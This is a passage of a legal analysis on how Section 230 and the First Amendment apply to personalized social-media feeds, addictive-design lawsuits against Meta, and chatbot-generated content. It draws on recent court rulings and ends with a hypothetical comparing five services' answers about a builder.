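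*Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted three other justices who had raised doubts similar to Justice Barrett's. Barthold called Barrett's opinion "Oddly Popular, Wholly Wrong" in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, an episode of TechFreedom's podcast, and defended constitutional protection for algorithms and AI.

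A California law, SB 976, brought Barrett's question to court. It restricts what it calls addictive feeds, meaning those that select or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A company may not knowingly give one to a minor without a parent's consent, and even then the default limit is an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and Google sued, arguing that their personalized feeds were their own speech. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the law.

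The companies had to identify the message their feeds conveyed. YouTube said the message was that the user would probably find the videos interesting and enriching. TikTok said much the same and added that the videos were consistent with its values. Nylah Anderson's mother had attributed a similar message to TikTok, but Davila did not think it was a message. He reasoned that the companies had decided to show people whatever would interest them and left software to predict what that was, so the feed was "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

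Davila's example was a run of cat videos. The platform shows a user more of them because its models predict that someone who finished some cat videos will finish more. Nobody in charge of the platform has decided that cats are good or that these clips are especially funny. Engineers chose the models' objective, but he saw nothing expressive in a general instruction to maximize engagement.

The companies also cited a 2011 Supreme Court case about drug sales representatives, who used records of what each doctor prescribed to make their pitches more effective. Davila accepted that data about an audience can make a message more compelling, but he distinguished using personal data to adapt a message from using it as a substitute for one. The sales representatives already had something to say, he reasoned, whereas a personalized feed "can potentially encompass anything".

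Davila distinguished moderation from personalization because when a company bans nudity or hate speech, people have made a moral judgment about a kind of content and apply it to everyone. The companies argued that the two were too intertwined to separate. Davila thought the companies' own descriptions of their systems showed two separate steps, in which rules first narrow the pool of videos and prediction models then rank what is left. He noted that a platform might condemn content encouraging self-harm in its rules while its ranking system promoted it. Meta argued that Kagan's footnote could not apply to Facebook because Facebook moderates its feed. Davila answered that including some moderation doesn't make the whole feed expressive.

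EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting California, welcomed the decision and described engagement-maximizing features as "content-agnostic". Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objected that the decision protects blocking speech but not recommending it. His objection has some force because, with billions of posts available, ranking a post near the bottom hides it almost as well as deleting it. Kagan's opinion also covers ordering a feed as well as removing posts, but she was describing companies that order posts by their own standards. Davila's distinction depends on why a post is placed where it is, so it will be hard to apply when a company combines its standards and its predictions about users into a single score.

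The ruling is preliminary and does not address Section 230. Davila warned that further evidence could change the result. Later in August he also refused to suspend the feed provisions while the companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported. In an earlier challenge to the same law, the Ninth Circuit had described a spectrum of feeds, from those that express the platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them. It held in 2025 that each platform's feed needs its own examination.

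Davila and Shwartz drew different conclusions from similar facts. Shwartz thought TikTok's feed did not respond solely to online behavior, because the algorithm also used a viewer's age, other demographic details and metadata, and she took this as a sign that TikTok was making its own choices. Davila thought a feed that used demographic data still reflected the user. His reading fits *Moody* better, because Kagan contrasted feeds that follow the user with feeds that apply the company's standards for content, and a viewer's age is not a standard for content.

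If expression comes from the company's standards, *Anderson* could perversely make a more careful company easier to sue, as it would be if immunity required neutrality. Suppose two companies rank clips by predicted interest, and each predicts a score of 0.70 for a dangerous stunt. The first applies no rules of its own, so the clip keeps its score. The second halves the score of dangerous stunts, so the clip falls to 0.35, but some viewers still see it and one is hurt. On Shwartz's reasoning, the second company has expressed a judgment through its feed and has no immunity for its recommendations. The first can answer that its feed only reflects its users. Shwartz did not endorse this result, since she left feeds driven only by users for another case, but she gave no reason that would rule it out.

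Under Davila's approach, the first company has no free-speech objection if a state restricts its feed. It keeps its Section 230 immunity only if ranking clips for one person counts as publishing them. If a court also held that it does not, the company would have neither protection.

### A narrower meaning for "publisher"

Matey would have reached that point without deciding whether a feed is speech. He avoided the term "first-party speech" because it risks confusing the constitutional meaning of speech with the statutory one. He asked what "publisher" meant in 1996. Congress was responding to *Stratton Oakmont*, and both that ruling and *Cubby* had distinguished publishers from distributors, who were liable only for what they knew or should have known. Matey concluded that Congress had removed publisher liability but not distributor liability. He blamed the contrary reading on *Zeran v. America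 Online* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit treated distributor liability as a form of publisher liability, and on the many courts that copied it.

He then divided Anderson's claims into three groups. TikTok was immune from claims that it hosted the clips, but not from claims that it kept distributing them once it knew that children were dying, or that it recommended clips it knew to be harmful. Whether any of this broke state law was a separate question.

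This approach avoids the perverse result in the example of the two companies, because liability depends on what a company knew and did rather than on how expressive its feed is. But anyone could put a company on notice by complaining, which would give the company a reason to take down the post even if the complaint was unsound. The approach also conflicts with *Barnes*, in which O'Scannlain refused to read the old categories of defamation law into the statute.

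Two concurrences in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Rohingya case before the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, also support a narrower reading.

Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit publishing to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. She would exclude promoting or recommending it, and connecting users. One of her examples was *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), in which a minor alleged that a dating app had matched him with adult men who abused him. The Ninth Circuit had held the app immune, but Berzon struggled to see what matching people by physical distance had to do with publishing.

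Berzon also agreed with *Anderson*, and thought tailoring made no difference. In her view, a recommendation carries a message from the company whether it comes from a custom-built feed, a general measure of engagement or a person choosing by hand. Under her rule, courts therefore don't have to decide how personalized a feed is. But the rule is broad, since even a list of the most popular posts would seem to count as a recommendation. Lindley had observed that every display needs some order, and Berzon did not explain which kinds of ordering a publisher could still use.

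Nelson gave tailoring much more weight. He argued that matching and network-building by modern algorithms fall outside any fair definition of publishing, and that feeds "custom-fit to individual users" are the clearest case. He believed Facebook's 2009 algorithm was not tailored, so he didn't want the full court to use the Rohingya suit to reconsider its precedents. He also argued that even if recommending is publishing, *Moody* suggests that the platform is publishing its own content.

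These arguments favor different kinds of feed. A feed fitted entirely to its user is the least like a newspaper, but also the least likely to carry a message from the company. Nelson seems to have noticed this problem, because he suggested that the court might also wait for a platform that boosts posts for "value-laden" editorial reasons, which would avoid Barrett's doubts. Such a platform would have a stronger claim to be speaking for itself, but it would also be doing what newspaper editors have always done. He thought TikTok might fit both descriptions, since its feed is highly personalized and he saw strong evidence that it favors some political narratives.

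Nelson's first argument is the better basis for a rule about personalization. He read *Moody* as treating personalized recommendations as the platform's expression, but Kagan found the expression in the companies' content standards. Courts can ask whether fitting a feed to one person resembles traditional publishing without deciding whether the feed expresses anything.

In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman criticized the judges for raising these issues at all. The trial judge had dismissed the case because the plaintiffs sued too late and had never mentioned Section 230. The plaintiffs then asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request in June 2026, arguing that the court's interpretation of the statute did not need revisiting (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

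## The view that a tailored service is a product with a design

Supporters of a third position argue that a company that builds an online service has the same duty as one that builds ladders, which is to take reasonable care that people don't get hurt using it. If a service injures someone because of how it works, and the company could have fixed the problem without reviewing anyone's posts, then a lawsuit over the injury does not treat the company as a publisher. A court can reject the Section 230 defense on that basis without deciding whether a feed is the company's own speech.

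### Lemmon v. Snap

The leading case concerned a speed filter in the messaging app Snapchat, not personalization. In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, ran off the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat, whose filter displayed the user's current speed over a photo or video. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design. Snapchat gave out trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them. The parents alleged that many users believed a picture taken at over 100 miles an hour would earn one, and that Snap knew or should have known this.

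In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit applied the *Barnes* test and let the claim go ahead. The claim rested on a manufacturer's duty, which Snap could have met by changing the filter without altering anything its users wrote. The filter and the rewards were Snap's own work, so the claim did not depend on information from anyone else. The court added that the parents could not have sued Snap for showing the young men other users' videos of reckless driving, even if those videos had encouraged them.

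### Massachusetts and Nevada

Instagram is a harder case than the speed filter, because most of its features do nothing without other people's posts. Massachusetts accuses Meta of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively and of misleading the public about its safety. The state's claim about compulsive use identifies four features:

- notifications, with about forty types switched on by default;
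- infinite scroll and autoplay, which remove the points where a user might stop;
- posts that disappear, such as "stories" that last 24 hours, which play on teenagers' fear of missing out;
- rewards at unpredictable intervals, including a deliberate delay between a user's swipe and the appearance of new posts, which the state compares to a slot machine.

In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026), decided on April 10, Justice Wendlandt of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims. Meta had argued that choosing how, when, for how long and to whom to show posts is publishing. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026), the court acknowledged that some case law supported Meta's reading but preferred to start from the common law, under which a publisher was liable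 for other people's words. Under the court's narrower reading, a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it concerns publishing and seeks to hold the company responsible for what the published material says. The state blamed Meta's features, so Section 230 did not bar the claim. The claims about misleading the public were simpler because they concerned Meta's own statements.

Goldman, in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, wrote that the ruling "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230's application in Massachusetts. "Eliminates" goes too far, because Meta would still be immune from a defamation claim over an Instagram post, where the injury comes from what the post says. Wendlandt took her test from a 2022 ruling of the Fourth Circuit, which later held Facebook immune in the suit over the Charleston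 church murders. That decision is consistent with the Massachusetts ruling, because the plaintiff in the Charleston case blamed the racist propaganda that Facebook had shown the killer.

The Nevada Supreme Court had already reached a similar result in *TikTok, Inc. v. Dist. Ct. (State of Nev.)* (2025). It followed that ruling in a case against Snap in February 2026 and again on April 24 in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Eighth Judicial District Court*. The justices wrote that Nevada was suing Meta over a "distinct duty to design a reasonably safe product". Meta objected that a duty to warn users would force it to speak. The justices answered that the warning would concern Meta's own features rather than anyone's posts, and that governments may require businesses to make truthful disclosures of this kind.

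These claims do not depend on calling an app a "product". This helps plaintiffs because Nelson doubted that Facebook is one under California law. In the Snap case, according to the text on FindLaw, the trial judge dismissed Nevada's product liability claim, but other claims, including negligence, went ahead. Massachusetts relied on its consumer protection statute and public nuisance law.

Both high courts assumed the allegations were true, as judges must at that stage. Massachusetts still has to prove them at a trial without a jury. Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case* reports that a judge has scheduled the trial for May 2027.

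### Meta's argument that design is publishing

In August 2026, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review both states' rulings. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in the Nevada case, Meta argues that nobody can publish anything without deciding how much to show, for how long and to whom. A newspaper, for example, chooses the size of its headlines and which stories continue on an inside page. Meta says Nevada is suing it for "publishing engaging third-party content in an engaging way".

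The lawyers also argue from the statute's phrase "publisher or speaker". They say "speaker" already protects a company from liability for what a post says, so "publisher" would be redundant unless it also covered how the company presents the post. But at common law, a newspaper that printed a libelous letter was liable as the letter's publisher even though someone else had written it. So "publisher" adds something to "speaker" even on Wendlandt's narrow reading.

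Meta's other main argument is that Nevada's court contradicted itself. The court held that the features fall outside Section 230 because they are Meta's own choices, and outside the First Amendment because they are not expressive enough. Meta says "both cannot be right", but they can be if some design choices are neither someone else's information nor a form of expression. The delay after a swipe is a good candidate, since it conveys no information to the user. A like count does convey information, and, as Meta points out, the Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that California could not make companies hide like counts from minors by default, because the rule singled out speech by its content. Courts may therefore have to examine a service feature by feature, as Kozinski did in *Roommates.com*.

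In its petition, Meta counts eight courts on its side of the Section 230 question and four against. It includes the Ninth Circuit among the eight because of *Dyroff*, but never cites *Lemmon*. It also includes a New York appellate court for its ruling in the Buffalo case, which the state's highest court has since upheld on other grounds for the main platforms. The exact count is therefore doubtful, but courts clearly disagree.

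By the end of August 2026, the justices had only given Meta extra time to file in each case. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Eighth Judicial District Court of Nevada* (2026) shows that Justice Kagan extended the deadline to August 10 for the Nevada petition, now No. 26-185. Justice Jackson set the same deadline in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Massachusetts* (2026), and MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported that petition on August 21. Such extensions are routine and don't indicate how the Court views the merits. In May the Court had refused to hear Meta's appeal in a similar suit by Vermont, as Fortune (2026) reported, but Meta argued there that Vermont's courts had no jurisdiction over it.

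### The March verdict and the price of a late defense

One design case had already reached a jury by March 2026, when jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a young woman's mental health as a child. Her suit, called the KGM case after her initials, was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. *Meta's Bay State Blues* (Ward, 2026) described the verdict and another against Meta in New Mexico as "multi-million-dollar". Meta then asked the trial judge to throw out the California verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

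The woman sued over her own injury, so she did not face the causation problem that defeated the Buffalo plaintiffs' claims against the main platforms. Her verdict is evidence that a jury can accept the design theory, but juries do not decide the scope of Section 230.

Meta would much rather have that question decided before a trial. In the federal litigation, which combines thousands of suits before one judge in California, it appealed as soon as the judge refused to dismiss some of the claims. Judge Nguyen's ruling of August 10, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, depended on the difference between immunity from suit and a defense to liability. Immunity from suit, which government officials often have, is a right not to go through a trial, so an appeal afterwards comes too late to protect it. A defense to liability is a reason the defendant should not lose, and an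 appeals court can still apply it after a trial.

Meta relied on a sentence in Section 230 stating that "[n]o cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen read the sentence as a rule about which law prevails, with some deliberate repetition in its wording. She wrote that Congress says so plainly when it wants to spare a defendant the trial itself, as it did in a public health emergency law that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". She agreed with the Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have decided the point. Massachusetts and Nevada have their own rules on appeals, which allowed Meta early review there, and both states' courts ruled against it.

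When a company can appeal affects what a case is worth, even if its defense would eventually succeed. Suppose an immediate appeal costs $300,000, while gathering evidence, going to trial and then appealing costs $5 million. A company certain to win on Section 230 would save money by settling for anything under $300,000 if it could appeal at once, or anything under $5 million if it had to wait. Plaintiffs' own trial costs limit their leverage, but they gain access to internal company documents along the way. Katz (2026) reported in *Meta, TikTok, Google Must Face 3,000+ Addiction Lawsuits* that more than 3,000 suits could go forward after the ruling.

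In July, Meta had asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency order to stop an August trial (MediaPost, *Meta Petitions Court To Halt States' Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026). Nguyen's ruling made that request moot. A week later, Meta was due in court against four states that accused it of designing its platforms to hook children and hiding the risks (Ruwitch, *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial*, 2026). It settled with the states that month.

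The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the ruling will hurt small services far more than Meta, which can afford to defend itself. Section 230 also protects community message boards and bloggers who host comments. EFF argues that if they face years of litigation before the defense can help them, they will remove lawful posts whenever someone threatens to sue, or stop hosting other people's speech. EFF also faults Nguyen for not discussing the statement by the court's larger panel in *Roommates.com* that the statute must protect websites from "costly and protracted legal battles", not only from ultimate liability.

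Trial judges can still dismiss a suit under Section 230 at the outset, so EFF overstates a well-founded worry about small hosts when it suggests that anyone who hosts speech will now have to go through evidence-gathering or a trial. Nguyen's ruling matters only when a judge refuses to dismiss. The ruling is likely to matter most for design claims, where the law is unsettled and a cautious judge may prefer to see the evidence. The trial judge in Meta's case, for example, let the claims that Meta had failed to warn users continue "for now" despite her doubts.

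### Whether a ranking can be a defective design

A judge can assess infinite scroll without knowing what anyone posted. A ranking algorithm is harder to assess this way because its purpose is to choose among posts, but some of its design decisions have nothing to do with any post's subject.

Suppose again that a platform gives a like 1 point and a comment 5, and that it now also adds 10 points times the chance that the viewer will still be watching after midnight.

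| | Likes and comments | Chance of watching after midnight | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.40 | 1% | 0.50 |
| Clip B | 0.20 | 5% | 0.70 |

Clip B goes first only because of the midnight term. Without seeing either clip, a jury could decide the term is unsafe for 13-year-olds, and the company could delete it without reviewing any posts. California's SB 976 similarly restricts feeds based on the data they use rather than what they show.

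Deleting the term would still put Clip A first, however, whereas removing Snapchat's speed filter would not have changed which messages anyone received. Under Wendlandt's test, this difference probably doesn't matter if the injury is lost sleep, because the content of the clips did not cause it. Nguyen's opinion repeats a Ninth Circuit rule that Section 230 bars any duty that requires a company to monitor third-party content, and deleting a term requires no monitoring. But the Ninth Circuit also held in *Dyroff* and the Rohingya case that matching users with posts is publishing, so its precedents would probably defeat the claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal addiction suits, ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement. She ruled the same way on endless feeds, so even claims over infinite scroll can fail in some courts.

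Meta's best reply is that the content must be part of the cause, because an endless supply of dull posts would keep nobody awake. That is true, though the particular content may not matter. Lindley's cat videos would not have driven the Buffalo gunman to murder, but a teenager who watches them until three in the morning loses as much sleep as one who stays up watching anything else.

The test gives the opposite result for a boy who copies a subway-surfing clip, because he would not have climbed onto a train if he had watched cat videos instead. But the company could have lowered the risk by switching off personalization for minors, which would not have required it to review posts. A court that looks only at whether the company could have fixed its design without monitoring content might therefore allow the claim, while one that follows Wendlandt would probably dismiss it. The design view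 is strongest for people injured by how long or how compulsively they use a service, and offers much less to people harmed by what a tailored feed showed them.

Many complaints combine both kinds of injury. According to Meta's petition, Nevada alleges that the features keep young people online too long and expose them to harmful material, such as posts that encourage a negative body image. If a jury awarded one sum for both, an appeals court would struggle to separate the part that Section 230 bars.

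Massachusetts and Nevada won their rulings without making ranking the test. Ranking is not among the four features that Massachusetts listed, and Nevada expressly disclaimed any attempt to impose liability for content "or its curation". Personal data did help Nevada establish jurisdiction over Meta, because the justices were persuaded partly by the company's collection of data from people in the state and its sale of advertising there.

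## Whether a chatbot's answer is the provider's own content

When a feed recommends a dangerous clip, everyone agrees that someone outside the company made it. A chatbot's answer may have no outside author, because the provider's software composes it. The dispute therefore shifts to the third part of the *Barnes* test, which protects a company only if the information came from another information content provider.

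### The argument that the provider is the speaker

Under Section 230, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information is a provider of it. If a chatbot writes a false sentence that no other person wrote, the company running it seems to be the only possible provider. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, distinguishes between systems that extract text and systems that generate it. In an interview for *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Sharma said that immunity often survives when AI pulls quotes or snippets from sources, as a search engine does. Sharma thinks chatbots look far more like authors because they produce new text fitted to a user's prompt.

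According to a written statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a chatbot's provider selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters under which it runs, while the user supplies only a prompt. According to the same statement, a platform may still keep its immunity when users post AI-generated text on it, because the platform is then only hosting the text.

Some items on this list are not enough to show that the answer is the provider's own content. Choosing training data is a general kind of involvement, and in *Roommates.com* Kozinski refused to treat everything a website does as "development". A company could choose its data with great care and still end up with a model that invents a criminal record. A better, narrower argument is that the company's system alone produced the false part of the answer.

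Justice Gorsuch came close to this argument in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. The statute lists what protected software does, including picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting content, and he was willing to assume that a search engine does no more than that. But artificial intelligence, he said, "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and in his view such output goes beyond the list and "is not protected", according to the Court's transcript.

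The remark has no legal force. Gorsuch made it while questioning a lawyer, he asked the lawyer to assume it was right, and the Court did not mention it in its short opinion. His reasoning is still useful. He was criticizing the "neutral tools" test because software can follow neutral rules and still generate content. A feed and a chatbot may both treat every subject alike. That supports immunity for the feed because other people made the posts, but it doesn't settle who made the chatbot's answer.

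Former Republican congressman Chris Cox and Democratic senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, also think that it doesn't cover chatbots' own output. Cox told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that a company has immunity only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content. When someone challenges ChatGPT's creations as illegal, he concluded, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass* reports that Wyden took the same position on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it had reportedly produced sexualized images of children. An article by Wyden and Cox (2023) ran under a headline that called AI "uncharted territory".

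Judges interpret the words Congress enacted, so they give little weight to what a law's sponsors say about it decades later. Cox's comment is persuasive mainly because it applies the statute's own definition.

### The argument that the provider is a host

A chatbot generates text in response to users' prompts, and it is trained on other people's writing. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, argued that Section 230 should cover generative AI because the output depends "entirely upon" what users ask for. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reported that Miers nevertheless expected the argument to be hard to win in court.

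"Entirely" is too strong, because two chatbots can answer the same question differently, and their developers' choices explain much of the difference. Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since taken nearly the opposite view. In Brown's article, Miers describes chatbots as "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions, and says providers are at least partial creators whom Section 230 does not protect. Miers still finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

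The argument from training text is more promising for providers. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* anticipates a defense that chatbots merely "remix" information in their training data. It argues that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information never existed in any form before the chatbot published it. By the same reasoning, the defense could succeed if the false information did exist. Section 230 protects "information" provided by another, and the same information can be expressed in different words. If a newspaper falsely reported that a man had gone to prison, and a chatbot repeats the claim in different words, the provider can argue that the newspaper supplied the information.

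This may be difficult to prove. A model stores what it learned in training as numbers spread across a network, and usually can't reliably identify the document a sentence came from. Proof is easier if the chatbot searched the web before answering, because the provider can then produce the page.

A bolder version treats the chatbot itself as the other information content provider. Brown raises this possibility because developers can't predict every response. But the statute defines a content provider as a "person or entity", which software probably is not. The company would also be immune under this version, and nobody can collect damages from a model. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that such immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

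#### Software that digests content

The best textual argument for host status relies on the definition Gorsuch discussed. Section 230 protects interactive computer services, including any "access software provider", which is a supplier of software or tools that do things such as "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A chatbot arguably analyzes a question and digests a lot of text to answer it. Justice Kavanaugh made a related point about recommendations in *Gonzalez*. He said courts don't usually read a statute to defeat itself, so the activities that qualify a website for protection should not also disqualify it.

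The same definition lists software that translates content. A translation uses words the original author never wrote, yet Congress evidently expected a translation tool to count as a protected kind of service. So a company may not become the source of information just by putting it in new words.

Eric Schnapper, the lawyer for the Gonzalez family, replied that the definition covers only one of three kinds of interactive computer service. He said Congress had in mind the software that companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy gave subscribers on diskettes. This reply hardly matters for a chatbot, because a company that lets many people use its servers fits the broader definition of an interactive computer service.

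The more serious difficulty is that a definition confers no immunity, as Matey argued in *Anderson*. It settles only the first part of the *Barnes* test. Every verb in the list also assumes existing content. A translator works from an original and a digest condenses something longer, but a chatbot that invents a conviction has no record of one to digest.

#### Tools that treat everyone alike

Hosts also rely on neutrality. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing about advertising tools for the law firm Katten, reason that a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user has an unlawful purpose, and that its output depends on what the user enters. On that reasoning, if a neutral feed keeps its immunity, a neutral text generator should too. Gorsuch's observation is the natural answer, since a generator that treats every user alike still writes the text.

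The argument may be more useful to a company that licenses a model from an AI developer. If a retailer uses such a model to answer customers on its website and the model invents a fact, the retailer can say that the information came from the developer. GZERO Media noted that courts will have to decide how Section 230 treats companies that use someone else's model on their own platforms. The retailer's defense would be weaker if it had instructed the model what to say or supplied the customer data that led to the false statement.

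### OpenAI's defense and the lack of a ruling

In November 2025, OpenAI raised Section 230 as a defense in its answer to the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Its main factual defense was that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

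The plea is weak evidence that OpenAI expects to win on this point. Defendants usually list every defense they might want later, because they can lose the ones they leave out. Character.AI, which runs a service where users talk to fictional characters, had not raised Section 230 in a similar case by October 2025. Pete Furlong, a policy researcher, told Nolan that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defense was probably not valid. But Furlong worked on the case against Character.AI, and lawyers can have tactical reasons for leaving out a defense.

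No court appears to have ruled on a chatbot provider's Section 230 defense. Nolan reported in October 2025 that there were no rulings on whether the statute covers AI-generated content, and in August 2026 Crowell & Moring still called how the statute applies to recent generative products an issue of first impression. Several pending cases could produce a ruling. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reports that three teenagers from Tennessee are suing xAI, alleging that Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. Women are suing separately over sexual deepfakes, and a California federal judge refused to pause their case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

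Another federal case in California concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly with ChatGPT playing a role. Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue in April 2026, ruling only that related state cases were no reason to halt it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Seeborg had written the ruling that comes closest to addressing whether a chatbot's answer is the provider's own content.

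### Ryan, Forrest and Bouck

The closest rulings involve older services that use generative AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), an artist who sold digital tokens sued after X suspended his accounts. He argued that Section 230 did not apply because X used generative AI to moderate content. Judge William Orrick held that the statute barred most of the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024). Orrick found no authority for denying platforms the statute's protection because they use AI, according to Crowell & Moring.

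*Ryan* was decided correctly but has little bearing on chatbots. Removing an account is a publisher's decision about someone else's content, whether an employee or a model makes it. X used its model to judge posts, and the lawsuit did not blame X for anything the model had written.

In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness, and Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. As Seeborg later described the ruling, Pitts accepted that optimizing an ad's appearance to attract engagement could contribute enough to its illegality to defeat the immunity. That is a generous reading of material contribution, because changing an ad's appearance does not make its claims any more false, though it might make a fraud look more credible.

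Seeborg considered stronger allegations in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, decided on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs had bought shares in a Chinese company after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads for investment groups. One ad appeared to show a Bank of America strategist promoting a free trading group with daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. The ads were part of a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up a stock and then sell their own shares.

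*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes the three Meta advertising tools that the plaintiffs blamed. Flexible Format selected the images, layout and placement that Meta predicted would perform best. Dynamic Creative recombined an advertiser's pictures and text into different versions for each viewer. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to produce new text and images.

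Seeborg relied most on the third tool, the only one that clearly generated text. He cited a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad offering "10% weekly returns". Some of the resulting ads repeated those words, while others contained language the journalist had not supplied, such as an invitation to earn steady income "with our proven system". Seeborg acknowledged that the tool would not have produced such lines without the scammers' input, but wrote that the new language "was all Meta". He reasoned that Section 230 lets a service structure the information users provide, but not create the information itself.

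In the journalist's test, the person typing supplied the promise of 10 percent a week, and the model added a second false claim by advertising a "proven system" that did not exist. A court applying the material contribution standard could hold Meta immune for the first claim but not for the second. But the test does not establish which words the actual scammers dictated, and the plaintiffs had not yet had to prove it.

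On the same day, Seeborg's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. Financial professionals had sued over similar stock scams, alleging that scammers had used their likenesses and that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg followed *Dyroff* and held that Meta was immune because the scammers alone had made the false statements and Meta's tools had only spread them.

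The same judge issued both rulings on the same day, and they fall on opposite sides of the central distinction in the chatbot debate. The judge treated choosing who sees an ad as hosting, but did not treat writing part of the ad that way. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that when a model outputs something new, rather than copying text from its index or from the user, Section 230 doesn't cover the new part.

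Baran and colleagues think Seeborg went further than he needed to. He could have held only that Meta contributed materially to the scammers' ads, but he also treated Meta as the creator of some of the language. The difference could matter once the immunity is gone. A company accused of helping someone else's fraud is generally liable only if it knew about the fraud. Some laws, including the federal ban on false advertising, can make a company liable for its own false statements without proof of knowledge or intent.

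Seeborg allowed the plaintiffs' claim that Meta had aided and abetted fraud, and his reasoning about knowledge could also affect chatbots. He thought Meta might have learned of the fraud when a scammer asked its tool for an ad combining a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous riches. Goldman objected that the judge had not seriously considered when a machine "knows" something. The objection is fair, because if processing a prompt amounts to knowledge, a chatbot's provider would know about almost everything its users ask for.

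Despite the plaintiffs' earlier success, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal law that blocks many class actions brought under state law over false statements about securities. To defeat the immunity, the plaintiffs had said that Meta helped write the false ads. That made the suit about Meta's own misstatements in connection with a stock purchase, which the law barred. In July, another ruling in the same federal district applied this reasoning to two related cases. These securities rulings would not affect most claims against chatbots.

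Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes *Forrest* and *Bouck* as part of a trend in which courts are more reluctant to apply Section 230 to AI tools, at least when deciding whether to dismiss a suit. Two trial-level rulings are weak evidence of a trend, and neither binds other judges.

### Five services asked about the same man

Suppose a homeowner named Dana wants to know whether John Doe, a builder, is honest. A former customer has written on a forum that Doe "took my $2,000 deposit and never finished the job". The accusation is false, because Doe finished the job. He has no criminal record. Dana asks five services about him, and Doe later sues the company behind each one over its answer.

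| Service | What Dana receives | Who supplied the false part | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | A link to the forum post | The customer | Host |
| Quoted snippet | "took my $2,000 deposit and never finished the job" | The customer | Host |
| Summary | "Customers say Doe takes deposits and abandons jobs." | The customer, but the service turned one complaint into a pattern | Host for the original complaint, speaker for the exaggeration |
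| Generated answer | "Doe was convicted of fraud in 2018." | The service | Speaker |
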